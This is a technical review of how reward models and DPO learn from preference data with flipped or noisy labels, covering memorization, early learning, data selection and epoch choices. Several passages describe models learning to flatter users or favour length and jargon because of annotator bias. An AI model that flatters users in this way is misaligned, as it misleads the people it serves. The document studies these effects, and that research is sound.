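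This is the clearest separation in any of the experiments on preference pairs. If margins follow a bell curve, a model that had memorized no pairs would have to rank about 82% of them correctly to produce it. The equivalent figure for DPO in Liang and colleagues' experiment was 61%, assuming a flip rate of 20%. The gap may reflect easier pairs rather than a difference between reward models and DPO, because the two experiments probably used different data. Liang and colleagues used TL;DR, while the loss distributions that Zhang and colleagues plot for this flip rate come from Skywork-Reward.

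Zhang and colleagues trained their reward models on HH-RLHF for two epochs. If they did the same here, the standard model had seen every flipped pair twice and still fitted most of them worse than most clean pairs. CRM, which kept many flipped pairs out of training altogether, separated flipped from clean pairs only slightly better, so two epochs of training on the wrong labels would not have made them much harder to detect.

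However, the test uses only the order of the losses. Memorization that added 1 to every margin would leave that order unchanged, even if it made the margins of many flipped pairs positive. The 78% is therefore good evidence that the model fits clean pairs first, but it doesn't show that the model still predicted the true label on the flipped pairs.

### How much accuracy survives

Most other experiments measure only how well finished reward models rank new pairs. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* has the widest set of results, from four base models and four datasets. The table gives the accuracy after flipping 30% of the training labels, as a percentage of the highest accuracy for the same model and dataset.

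| Training data | OPT-350m | TinyLlama-1B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| LMSYS | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |

The paper concludes that flipped labels have no effect on performance until they make up 30% to 40% of the data. This understates their effect, because performance is measured as a share of the highest accuracy, and a model that guesses already gets half the pairs right. If the highest accuracy was 70%, guessing would score 71%. Llama-2-7B's score of 78.9% on HH-RLHF would then mean an accuracy of about 55%, a loss of roughly three quarters of its advantage over guessing. Most of the other results are much better, but few show no effect.

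The models also became less confident with more flips. The probability they gave to the chosen response moved towards 50%, usually without crossing it. The Bradley-Terry loss should produce this shift, because random flips weaken the preferences in the data without reversing them.

Lower confidence made the models better calibrated. The authors measured calibration by entering each test pair in both orders, grouping the predictions by probability, and comparing each group's average prediction with how often the first response was better. For UltraFeedback, the average gap fell from 0.183 with no added flips to 0.086 with 30%. A model that is 90% confident but right 72% of the time, for example, has a gap of 0.18.

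Flipped labels reduced the models' overconfidence, but this doesn't show that their judgment improved, because, as the paper notes, a model that always predicts 50% has a calibration error of zero.

Reward models do not always tolerate label noise. On Skywork-Reward, Zhang and colleagues' standard model lost 14 points of accuracy when only 20% of labels were flipped. They also used a reward model trained with 30% flipped labels to train a language model. The quality of the language model's responses, as scored by a separate reward model, declined late in training. Its win rate was 48.7%, compared with 74.3% for a language model trained with a clean reward model. Training pushes a language model toward responses that score highly, so the language model can exploit reward-model errors that have little effect on accuracy over ordinary pairs.

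### Converting random ratings into flips

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, report similar tolerance with graded labels. Each pair in their dataset, HelpSteer2, is rated from −3 (the first response is much worse) to +3 (much better). Their reward model learns cutoffs that divide the margin into seven ranges, one for each rating. They replaced between 25% and 100% of the ratings with random ones, trained Llama-3.1-8B for five epochs, and tested it on clean data.

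The flip rate in a "50% random" dataset is below 50%, because a random rating has only a 3 in 7 chance of favouring the wrong response. It has a 1 in 7 chance of being a tie and a 3 in 7 chance of favouring the right response. The table assumes the original rating was correct and not a tie.

| Random ratings | Reversed | Ties | Flip rate among the rest | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
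| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21.4% | 7.1% | 23% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32.1% | 10.7% | 36% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 42.9% | 14.3% | 50% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

After this conversion, the results are less remarkable and broadly in line with the binary experiments. The model with 75% random ratings had a flip rate of about 36%, and it kept roughly two thirds of its advantage over guessing on RewardBench.

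The team also shifted ratings up or down by one level and found almost no effect, even after shifting all of them. But a one-level shift can at most turn a slight preference into a tie, or a tie into a slight preference, so the flip rate was zero. The RewardBench scores ranged from 80.8% to 84.6% in no consistent order, which suggests that differences of 3 or 4 points between single runs mean little.

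The run with entirely random ratings is the most informative about memorization, because the model could fit its training data only by memorizing it. Afsharrad and colleagues report that the model's training scores barely improved. Five epochs at their learning rate were apparently too few for an 8-billion-parameter model to memorize much, whereas image classifiers can fit random labels almost perfectly given enough passes. However, the test Afsharrad and colleagues used is strict, since it scores the exact rating as well as the direction of the preference.

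In the partly random runs, the training scores also got worse as the noise increased. These scores combine clean and corrupted pairs, so they cannot show when the model fitted each kind.

Some of the measured tolerance to noise might also be the result of early stopping. In the general set-up, the team kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on validation data. If they did the same in the noise experiments, where the validation labels were clean, a model could have peaked and then got worse as it memorized wrong ratings, and the published score would still come from the peak.

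### Tolerance without any order of learning

A reward model can tolerate flipped labels without going through an early-learning phase. For example, a model with a single adjustable weight, for whether a response answers the question, learns to rank new pairs correctly as long as most labels are correct, regardless of the order of the training data. It cannot memorize individual pairs, so it has no late memorization phase for early stopping to avoid.

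This kind of averaging also gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy a model should lose. Randomly flipping a fraction ε of the labels multiplies the average pull by 1 − 2ε but leaves the variation between pairs about the same. N pairs with flips are then about as useful for finding a shared pattern as N(1 − 2ε)² clean pairs. At a flip rate of 30%, that is 16% of the data, equivalent to halving the dataset about 2.6 times.

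*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* also reports results for datasets of different sizes, which can be used to check this. On SafeRLHF, each doubling of the data improved accuracy by 2.4% to 4.7%, depending on the model. If averaging were the only effect, a flip rate of 30% would therefore reduce accuracy by about 6% to 12%. The actual losses were 6% to 15% of the highest accuracy, so memorization can account for little of the loss on this dataset.

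The HH-RLHF results fit less well. Between 10% and 25% of the pairs were enough to reach 95% of full accuracy, which suggests a loss of around 5%, but the models lost 7% to 21%. Harmful memorization or unstable training could explain the additional loss, and the final accuracies don't distinguish between the two.

Liu and Lu trained networks on modular addition with each of three optimizers. Early in training, the networks fitted wrong answers slightly faster than right ones, but they still learned the rule for addition in the end. High final accuracy on new problems therefore doesn't prove that a network learned the correct answers first.

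*Reason to Rote* measured early learning directly by scoring the mislabelled training problems at each stage, once against the wrong answer in the data and once against the correct one. By step 4,000, the model gave the correct answer to nearly all of them, although it had never seen those answers. It began to produce the wrong ones only afterwards. The same test on flipped preference pairs would need only one accuracy curve, because a model that disagrees with the flipped label agrees with the correct one.

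### The claim that noise forces memorization

Some recent work takes the opposite view, that standard training makes reward models memorize wrong labels. *CleanRM* (2026) and Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, both support it with a formula. If a label has a probability ρ of being wrong, the expected loss is

(1 − ρ) · (loss against the true label) + ρ · (loss against the wrong label).

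Training reduces the whole sum, so it also pushes the model towards the wrong label. However, the formula holds for any model at any point in training, including the model with one weight, which cannot memorize anything. With two possible labels, the prediction that minimizes the sum still favours the true label whenever ρ is below one half. If ρ is above one half, as it can be with systematic flips, the model can learn the wrong preference as a general rule without memorizing any pair.

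*CleanRM* also points out that developers generally can't work out from noisy labels alone how many are wrong, so they need some clean ones. CRM has the same problem, because developers have to set how many pairs it discards. Zhang and colleagues suggest relabelling a random 5% of the data to estimate this.

Experiments by Pan and colleagues offer some indirect support for peak and decline. The researchers flipped some of the labels, then trained small networks to score single responses. On HelpSteer, the standard networks had a squared error of 0.083. Co-teaching, an older method in which two classifiers choose low-loss examples for each other much as in CRM, reduced the error only to 0.080. LabelWave, which needs no clean data to choose when to stop training, reduced it to 0.069. The standard networks also stopped early, but by a simpler rule, so the choice of stopping point seems to have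 mattered.

These networks differ greatly from ordinary reward models, though. They used fixed features from an existing reward model, could train for up to 600 epochs, and never compared two responses.

### How far reward models show early learning

The case that models fit clean pairs before flipped ones is stronger for reward models than for DPO or IPO, because a standard reward model's losses distinguished flipped pairs well when 40% of pairs were flipped. Reward models probably also predict the true label on flipped pairs before memorizing the wrong one, at least when flips are random and the better response is reasonably easy to recognize, but nobody has published the training curve that would confirm this.

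It is still unproven that a reward model's performance peaks and then declines during training. The drop on Skywork-Reward is between finished models trained at different flip rates, not between checkpoints from a single run, and Afsharrad and colleagues may have selected their checkpoints in a way that would conceal a decline. A reward model that gets worse in its second epoch would be more direct evidence, but only if memorized errors were the cause. Establishing that requires comparing models trained on a given pair with models that weren't, as *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) does.

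## Pairs learned late: wrong, ambiguous or hard

Zhang and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in their dataset, and most of the highest-loss pairs were flipped ones. But if high loss separated clean from flipped pairs equally well in a dataset with 5% wrong labels, only 21% of the highest-loss pairs would be flipped. The rest would be correctly labelled pairs that the model learned slowly for some other reason.

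### A stable order of learning

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measured how late DPO learns each pair. They define a pair's learned step as the first training step after which its margin stays above 0.4:

learned step = the smallest t such that z > 0.4 at every step after t.

A pair doesn't count as learned if its margin rises above 0.4 and later drops back. To reach 0.4 at β = 0.01, the value in the team's main training runs, the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one must grow by a factor of e⁴⁰, or more than 10¹⁷. A margin of 0.4 also means that the model gives the recorded preference a probability of about 60%. If judges split 55 to 45 on a pair, a perfectly calibrated model gives it a margin of only 0.2, so an ambiguous pair can stay "unlearned" however long training lasts.

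Gao and colleagues tracked 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback across 40 runs, training four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on ten different subsets of the training data each. The models learned the pairs in much the same order every time. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that some pairs are inherently harder than others, but wrong labels would produce a stable order too. The 300 pairs kept the same labels in every run and none of the models trained on them, so a model that had learned the true preferences would put the mislabeled pairs last each time.

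For the same reason, the learned step can't show when a model memorizes an error. A flipped test pair counts as learned only if the model has picked up the wrong preference from other pairs.

Finding the learned step means scoring every pair after every update, which takes a lot of compute. As a substitute that needs less, the team split the training data in half, trained a DPO model on each half, and measured its loss on the other half. They did this three times with different splits and averaged each pair's losses. For all four models, the correlation between this validation loss and the learned step, each averaged over runs, was about 0.93.

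### Training without the hardest pairs

Selective DPO, the team's training method, keeps only the pairs with the lowest validation loss, which on UltraFeedback meant the easiest half. On the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval 2, it raised the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 12.5% with ordinary DPO to 28.9% for Mistral-7B, and from 15.5% to 25.3% for Llama-3-8B. Some of this gain comes from longer answers. Correcting for length reduces it from 16 points to 12 for Mistral-7B and from 10 to 7 for Llama-3-8B. The method also presents easy pairs first, but shuffling them gave similar results, so the benefit came mainly from leaving out the hard pairs.

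If the hard pairs did harm only because their labels were wrong, correcting the labels should have worked about as well. But when the team reversed the labels that a separate reward model classified as wrong, win rates rose by less than 1 point. The reward model must have missed some errors, but the difference is large enough to suggest that wrong labels were not the main problem.

Gao and colleagues argue that the hard pairs exceed the model's capacity. They trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes on Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, a small curated dataset, adding pairs from easy to hard. The 3-billion-parameter model performed best with the easiest 64% of the data, the 7-billion model with 71% and the 14-billion model with 81%. Largely the same pairs were easy for all three models, so roughly a sixth of the dataset seems to have harmed the smallest model and helped the largest. If those pairs were mislabeled,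 they should not have become useful to a larger model.

Another possible reason for this trend is that a weaker model's ranking spreads the wrong labels more widely, so removing them discards more good pairs too. The peaks are also estimates from curves fitted to ten runs per size on a single dataset.

Examples from Argilla's ranking suggest that pairs are learned late for more than one reason. In the easiest pairs, the rejected response often babbles, with giggles and stage directions. About 60% of the way through the ranking, the labels are correct but the tasks need particular skills, such as adding 62,944,725 to 438,869,736,559,012 or translating Japanese into Filipino. At the very end, some labels look plainly wrong. In one pair, the task is to decide whether a sentence about paying for World Cup tickets follows from a short text. The rejected response is "Yes", and the chosen one is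 an excited speech about passports that never picks an option. The model had learned from easier pairs to avoid that style, so it ranked the rejected response higher.

Discarding all late-learned pairs can therefore lower accuracy. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, Mistral-7B scored 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO, which kept 50% of the pairs. Keeping 60% raised the score to 28.6%. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but the team also attributes it to the loss of mathematical pairs. Gemma-2-9B showed no such drop.

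### Two attempts at reversing the labels

Reversing the labels of late pairs is a more direct test of whether they are wrong. Two groups tried it and got opposite results.

| | Gao and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Argilla-dpo-mix-7k | HH-RLHF |
| Training method | DPO | Reward model |
| Measure of difficulty | Average loss of three models that had not trained on the pair | Average margin of ten models that had |
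| Labels reversed | Hardest 40% | Weakest 20%, as two separate tenths |
| Other training data | Easier pairs, presented first | None |
| Measure of success | Quality of the model's responses | Accuracy on held-out pairs |
| Result | Did not repair the damage | Accuracy improved |

The fraction reversed could alone explain the disagreement. Reversing a group of labels reduces the number of errors only if more than half of them are wrong. Suppose 10% of Argilla's labels are wrong, and all of them are among the hardest 40% of pairs. Reversing that group corrects those errors but introduces new ones in 30% of the dataset, so the error rate triples. The failed reversal is good evidence that most of the hardest 40% were not wrong, but a quarter of them could still have been. Reversing only the last 5% or 10% would have been a better test, since the errors in the examples were there.

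Wang and colleagues reversed the labels of narrower groups of pairs, in a dataset with more errors. GPT-4 disagreed with most of the original labels on the lowest-margin validation pairs, so by its judgement reversal would correct far more labels than it made wrong. GPT-4 agreed with 54.4% of the labels where the average margin was near zero, so reversing those would not have helped.

They also trained a separate reward model on each tenth of the data. Models trained on either of the two weakest tenths did worse than guessing on held-out pairs, and those trained on the next two were correct about half the time. If the team had reversed the weakest 40%, half of the reversed pairs would have been close to ties.

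The two measures of difficulty also mean different things. A high loss on a pair the model has never seen may only show that the model cannot judge that pair well. The reward models in the HH-RLHF experiment had already trained on the recorded labels, so a margin that is still negative is stronger evidence that the label is wrong.

Correcting labels might improve a reward model's accuracy without fixing a language model's output, because a DPO model can get better at ranking responses while getting worse at writing them.

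A stronger model could help tell the three kinds of late pair apart. Compared with a weaker one, it should have higher margins on hard pairs, margins still near zero on ambiguous ones, and more negative margins on wrong ones. This works only if the stronger model has not learned the annotators' mistakes as a general pattern.

### When the wrong labels share a feature

A model can also learn flipped pairs early. Suppose annotators always choose the longer answer, which is better in 70% of pairs, so the other 30% are flipped. We can extend the earlier illustration from one shared feature to two, quality with strength a and length with strength c, and leave out the private features.

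As before, the net push on the weight for quality is 0.4a. No pair pushes against length, because every chosen answer is the longer one. At the first step, the margins measured against the recorded labels grow in proportion to

- clean pairs: c² + 0.4a²
- flipped pairs: c² − 0.4a²

If both features have a strength of 1, these rates are 1.4 and 0.6. The model starts to fit the wrong labels immediately, whereas if the same fraction of labels were flipped at random, it would first move away from them.

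If quality is twice as strong as length, the flipped pairs move away from their labels at first. But under DPO their margins fall only to about −0.07, and they return to zero by the time the clean margins reach about 1. From then on, the model ranks the longer answer first on every pair. It has not memorized individual pairs, so the wrong preference carries over fully to new prompts. To avoid this, a developer would have to stop training during the brief dip.

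Flattery can work the same way. A user might ask for comments on a business plan whose costs don't add up. One answer praises the plan, the other points out the mistake, and the annotator picks the praise. In many other pairs the user is right and the agreeable answer is better. Training on those correctly labeled pairs teaches the model to favor agreeable answers, which also helps it fit the wrong label on the business plan pair.

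*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) cites a similar analysis of DPO, which attributes a model's reliance on irrelevant features to direct bias in the preferences and to correlation between those features and real quality. The annotators in the length example introduce both.

### Flips that depend on the pair

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, tested DPO on preference labels flipped according to each pair's content. They scored each pair with a formula based on features such as its length and flipped the label of every pair that scored above a threshold, which left no correct labels among pairs of that kind. They adjusted the formula to flip between 10% and 40% of the data.

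The formula used the average length of the two responses and how much their lengths differed, but not which one was longer. It could therefore flip pairs with unusually long answers, for example, but could not reproduce an annotator who always picks the longer answer.

The team trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, for one epoch and tested it on new pairs with correct labels. The table compares its accuracy with a simple prediction. If a model trained without flipped labels ranks a share A of new pairs correctly, and training with flipped labels teaches it to reverse its judgement on the affected kind of pair, its accuracy at flip rate ε should fall to A − ε(2A − 1).

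| Flip rate | HH_Golden: measured | HH_Golden: predicted | UltraFeedback: measured | UltraFeedback: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% | – | 68.2% | – |
| 10% | 93.5% | 89.1% | 61.8% | 64.6% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 79.3% | 58.6% | 60.9% |
| 30% | 73.3% | 69.6% | 55.4% | 57.3% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 59.8% | 51.9% | 53.6% |

The match is close on both datasets, though the run without flips on UltraFeedback used a larger training set. Random flips should have done much less damage on HH_Golden, where the chosen responses are so easy to recognize that the model makes almost no mistakes without flips. DPO had apparently learned the flips as a rule by the end of the first epoch, before it had seen any pair twice, so stopping then would have been too late.

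Accuracy also understates the harm from flipped labels. With 10% of the labels in HH_Golden flipped, the model still ranked 93.5% of new pairs correctly, but its win rate against its starting model fell from 87% to 34%.

The team's own method, FA-DPO, estimates how likely each label is to be wrong and adjusts the loss accordingly. It kept accuracy at 98% or more on HH_Golden at every flip rate, but its results depended heavily on a warm-up period of plain DPO. At a 20% flip rate, accuracy was 97% to 99% with the warm-up and 77% to 85% without it. For the warm-up to help, the model must still rank many of the flipped pairs opposite to their labels when the warm-up ends. So DPO probably learned the clean pairs first here too, and then the flipped ones within the same epoch.

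FA-DPO's estimate used length features like those that had determined the flips, an advantage developers rarely have. Even so, this version of FA-DPO would fail if an annotator always picked the longer answer, because its features don't record which answer is longer. Labels alone can't show which answer is better. If 90% of judges prefer A and 80% of labels are then flipped, A wins 26% of recorded comparisons. It also wins 26% if only 10% prefer A and 20% of labels are flipped. A method can choose between these explanations only by relying on what the model has learned from other pairs.

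### How strongly annotators lean

Labels in real preference data favour surface features, though less strongly than in the length example. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that the chosen answer was the longer one in 56% to 63% of pairs, depending on the dataset. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined a sample of a popular reward-model dataset and found that when only one response used a list, the labels favoured that response 65.5% of the time. A longer or better organized answer is often the better one, so these figures are not flip rates.

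A small bias can still have a large effect. Answers with technical jargon won 54.4% of comparisons with answers that had none. Yet when Bharadwaj and colleagues added needless jargon to answers, reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges more than half the time.

Preference data favours flattery only weakly on average, but much more strongly in some kinds of pair. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to grade how far each response agreed with the user. In HH-RLHF, the chosen response was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries. Much of the preference for agreement appeared in pairs where the user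 was right.

However, when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, the labels slightly favoured the less agreeable answer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) conjectures that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. In Chatbot Arena the same person does both, but the datasets also differ in many other ways.

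Using AI judges to label pairs doesn't reliably prevent sycophancy. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) found that a reward model trained on AI preferences still rewarded flattery, even though the written principles guiding those preferences discouraged it. Checking the labels may not reveal the problem. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) found little sign of sycophancy in the training pairs for OLMo 3, an open language model, even though the model became more sycophantic during DPO.

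Singhal and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that these biases affect which pairs are learned early and which late. They tracked reward-model margins on each training pair over several epochs, and most stayed near zero. When the model confidently disagreed with a label, it had nearly always preferred the longer answer and the annotator the shorter one. Some of those labels were probably wrong, but others must have been correct exceptions to the pattern that longer answers are better. A developer who discarded or reversed the high-loss pairs would lose the examples that could teach the model not to rely on length.

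This also makes the successful reversal on HH-RLHF harder to interpret. Reward models that share a bias will give low margins to correct labels that contradict it, and reversing those labels will improve scores on held-out labels from the same annotators. GPT-4's judgements provide a partial check, but Bharadwaj and colleagues found that AI judges chose flattering answers about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

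Models may not pick up all such shortcuts at the start. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gave less weight to pairs whose margins changed when formatting, wordiness and tone were neutralized. An ordinary reward model ranked 91.3% of easy test pairs correctly but only 41.3% of hard ones, where surface cues are less reliable. Accuracy on the hard pairs was 40.2% when each pair's sensitivity to these changes was measured once, early in training, and 50.0% when it was measured throughout. If the model had relied on the same shortcuts from the start, one early measurement should have been enough.

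How early a model learns a pair is therefore a poor guide to whether the pair's label is correct. The table gives an example of each combination of early or late learning and correct or incorrect label. It omits ambiguous pairs, because neither label is an error for them.

| | Correct label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| **Learned early** | A clear answer chosen over one full of giggling and stage directions | Praise for a flawed business plan chosen over an answer that points out the mistake, in data that usually rewards agreement |
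| **Learned late** | The right sum of two very large numbers chosen over a wrong one, for a model that is weak at arithmetic | The excited speech about passports chosen over the correct answer, "Yes" |

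## What preference training memorizes

A model can fit a pair early by memorizing it or late by learning a general rule, so timing alone does not show which happened.

### Counterfactual memorization

*What do Reward Models Memorize?* separates memorization from rule learning with a measure called counterfactual memorization. Take the probability σ(z) that a model gives to the recorded preference, where z is the margin. Average it over models that trained on the pair, and subtract the average over models that did not:

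memorization = E[σ(z) | trained on the pair] − E[σ(z) | did not train on the pair].

In one invented pair, a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the label correctly ranks "Canberra" above "Sydney". In another, a user asks how to boil an egg, and a flipped label ranks "Why do you ask?" above clear instructions.

| Pair | Models that trained on it | Models that did not | Memorization | Highest possible |
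|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra (clean) | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Egg (flipped) | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

A model learns from the other training pairs to prefer the egg instructions, so it must have memorized the opposite label if it gives that label a probability of 0.85. Models rank the Canberra pair correctly even without training on it, so there is little for them to memorize.

The score measures how much a model's output depends on training on a particular pair, so a wrong label can still get a low score. For example, if models have learned as a general rule that annotators prefer long answers, a padded answer might get 0.90 from models that trained on its pair and 0.85 from models that didn't.

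### Reward models with and without each pair

*What do Reward Models Memorize?* trained 25 reward models, starting from Llama-3.2-1B, on each of two datasets: PRISM (about 58,000 pairs) and an English-language part of Community Alignment (137,000 pairs). Each pair was in the training data of 20 models and held out from the other five. The study held out whole users rather than single pairs, so a model could not learn a held-out user's tastes from that user's other choices.

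The team trained for three epochs because it wanted to study memorization. Accuracy on unseen pairs was highest after the first epoch, then fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment.

On PRISM, the training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new epoch. The weights do not change at that boundary. The only difference is that the next batch contains pairs the model has already seen, so training on a pair once must be enough to lower its loss. This effect cannot appear in the training curve from a single pass.

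Most pairs ended up with high probabilities whether or not a model had trained on them, and few were strongly memorized. On Community Alignment, the best predictor of memorization was how clearly people preferred the chosen response. On PRISM, the best predictor was which language models wrote the two responses, followed by how clearly people preferred the chosen one.

PRISM users rated each response from 1 to 100. As the gap between two ratings grew, models that had trained on the pair became steadily more confident, while the other models' confidence hardly changed except at extreme gaps. The paper calls this a misallocation, since an ideal reward model would learn general rules for clear preferences and memorize only subtle or controversial pairs. But pairs that were easy for the users may not have been easy for the models. If they had been, the models would have ranked them confidently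 without training on them, leaving little to memorize.

The pattern also has less interesting possible explanations. On PRISM, the loss function included the rating gap, so training treated clear preferences differently from the start. On Community Alignment, the loss did not include a gap, but the team had to estimate the human margin from how often different users picked each response to the same prompt. Where users disagree, the dataset contains contradictory labels for the same pair, and no model can memorize both, which alone could make memorization look stronger on clear pairs.

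### Exceptions to learned rules

The responses in PRISM came from 21 language models. The reward models never saw the names of these models, but they learned to recognize their styles and ranked them in much the same order as users did. When a usually popular model lost a comparison, the reward models predicted the result poorly if the pair was unseen and much better if they had trained on it, so they were memorizing exceptions to users' usual ranking.

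All the responses in Community Alignment came from one model, so this shortcut was not available. Memorization there was high for users with no more than a secondary education, almost all of whom had joined in a second round of recruitment. The team found no difference in these users' English or topics that would explain it.

Other memorized pairs were exceptions to different patterns. The most memorized region of PRISM contained very short chosen responses, some a single word, although the reward models generally favoured long ones. The models generalized well to pairs in which the user preferred a compliant answer, but had to memorize those in which the user preferred a refusal. Some of these labels may be wrong, but many short answers and refusals are correct.

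### Clean pairs get memorized too

Memorization was strongest on pairs with large human margins, whose labels are the least likely to be wrong. This is evidence against a simple account in which a model first learns a general rule from the clean pairs and then memorizes the mislabeled ones.

The earlier illustration, with one shared feature and many private ones, predicts some memorization of clean pairs. Suppose 30% of labels are flipped and training has just brought the flipped pairs up to a margin of zero. Private features have then raised the probability of the recorded label from 0.29 to 0.50 on flipped pairs and from 0.71 to 0.79 on clean pairs. Each flipped pair gains nearly three times as much, but clean pairs are more common and account for about 44% of all the memorization. So memorized clean pairs are compatible with early learning. The illustration does not predict that memorization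 increases with the human margin, because a stronger shared feature leaves less to memorize.

The study cannot establish the order of learning, because it measured memorization only at the end of training. It also didn't deliberately flip any labels, so it cannot show which of the memorized labels were wrong. The models were small and were fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, here about 2% of the total. Earlier work generally finds that LoRA and similar methods memorize less than full fine-tuning. A smaller experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model gave very similar results, but that model is still far smaller than leading reward models. The scores for individual pairs are also noisy, because the study used only five models to estimate what happens without a given pair.

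### The one-epoch rule

Many developers train reward models for only one epoch. An early reason was that OpenAI researchers reported in 2022 that test loss can rise after the first epoch. In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) saw the same rise after one to two epochs in reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters.

Developers can also keep a reward model from becoming too confident in each label. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model for businesses, describes a reward model trained in two stages. The second stage used about 350,000 high-quality examples and a lower learning rate, and many of its labels were probabilities rather than simple wins. Cohere labeled the best-established preferences 0.999 and established ties 0.5. With a label of 0.999, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest at a reward margin of 6.9, whereas with a label of 1 it keeps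 falling as the margin grows.

Recent papers differ in how many epochs they use. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used one epoch for a 72-billion-parameter reward model, after longer schedules gave worse results. *RLBFF* (2025) also used one epoch for its Bradley-Terry models, but three for reward models that generate their verdicts as text. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) used two.

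*RewardBench 2* (2025), a harder successor to the RewardBench test, checked the rule directly. The table gives average scores out of 100, and guessing would score 25 on most parts of the test.

| Starting model | Training data | Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu | 0.000001 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu | 0.000003 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
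| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu | 0.00002 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Skywork | 0.000003 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Tulu | 0.000003 | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

A second epoch helped at the two lower learning rates and hurt at the highest. The best stopping point therefore depends on how far each step moves the model as well as on the number of passes over the data. Eight of the 18 best models in the study had trained for two epochs.

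Label quality may also matter. An AI judge labelled the Tulu pairs, and the Skywork pairs had been filtered, so both datasets may contain fewer random errors than HH-RLHF. If a second epoch is harmful because of wrong labels, a model should be able to train for more epochs on cleaner data before it gets worse. But these reports did not compare clean and noisy versions of one dataset across epochs, so they don't show whether label quality is the cause.

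Test loss can also rise without any drop in accuracy. Suppose a reward model ranks 70% of new pairs correctly, and every margin is either +0.85 or −0.85. Its average loss is 0.61. If further training stretches the margins to +3 and −3 without changing any ranking, the loss rises to 0.95, which is worse than the 0.69 for guessing. The model has become overconfident, which could happen through memorizing clean pairs alone. The drops in accuracy on PRISM and Community Alignment are stronger evidence of harm than a rising loss, but like the falling DPO win rates, they don't show that wrong labels caused the harm.

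### One unlucky comparison

Zhu and colleagues explain overfitting with a three-armed bandit, a toy problem in which each arm stands for a possible response. The true rewards are 1, 0 and 0, so a judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model picks arm 1 over either of the others with probability e/(e + 1), or about 0.73. The dataset compares arm 1 with arm 2 a thousand times, but with arm 3 only once.

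Arm 1 wins about 731 of the thousand comparisons with arm 2, so its estimated lead over arm 2 is log(731/269), or about 1, which is correct. But there is only one comparison between arms 1 and 3, and arm 3 wins it with probability 0.27. If arm 3 wins, the loss on that comparison is −log σ(r₃ − r₁), where r₁ and r₃ are the estimated rewards. This loss keeps falling as r₃ rises, so full training drives arm 3's estimated lead to infinity. A language model that maximizes the estimated reward will then always choose arm 3, whose true reward is 0.

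If arm 1 wins instead, its estimated lead over arm 3 becomes infinite. The ranking is correct, but the confidence is absurd.

A short training run avoids the wrong ranking. When all the estimates start out equal, one gradient step changes each arm's estimate in proportion to its wins minus its losses. In the unlucky case, these are

- arm 1: 731 − 270 = 461
- arm 2: 269 − 731 = −462
- arm 3: 1 − 0 = 1

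Arm 1 is far ahead, even though it lost to arm 3. With continued gradient descent, arm 3 eventually overtakes it, but this takes about 80 times as long as it takes the gap between arms 1 and 2 to come within 5% of its true value. This is a small example of early learning, since gradient descent fits the common comparison quickly and the isolated error much later.

The bandit is only a loose analogy for language models. In most preference datasets, each response occurs in only one or a few pairs, so if a model treated every response as a separate arm, almost all of its arms would be like arm 3. Real reward models can do better because responses share features. The bandit is therefore a better analogy for rare kinds of preference than for rare pieces of text.

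### Softening the labels

Zhu and colleagues' remedy, iterative data smoothing, changes the labels as well as the model. After each epoch, it moves each label part of the way towards the model's current prediction:

new label = (1 − s) · old label + s · σ(z).

They set s to 0.7 in their language-model experiments. Suppose a flipped pair starts with a label of 1, and the model gives the recorded preference a probability of only 0.3. The label falls to 0.51 after one update and, if the prediction stays the same, to 0.36 after another, which favours the correct response. But if the model has already memorized the error and predicts 0.9, the label falls only to 0.93 and then 0.91. Smoothing therefore relies on early learning, as the correction methods for DPO do.

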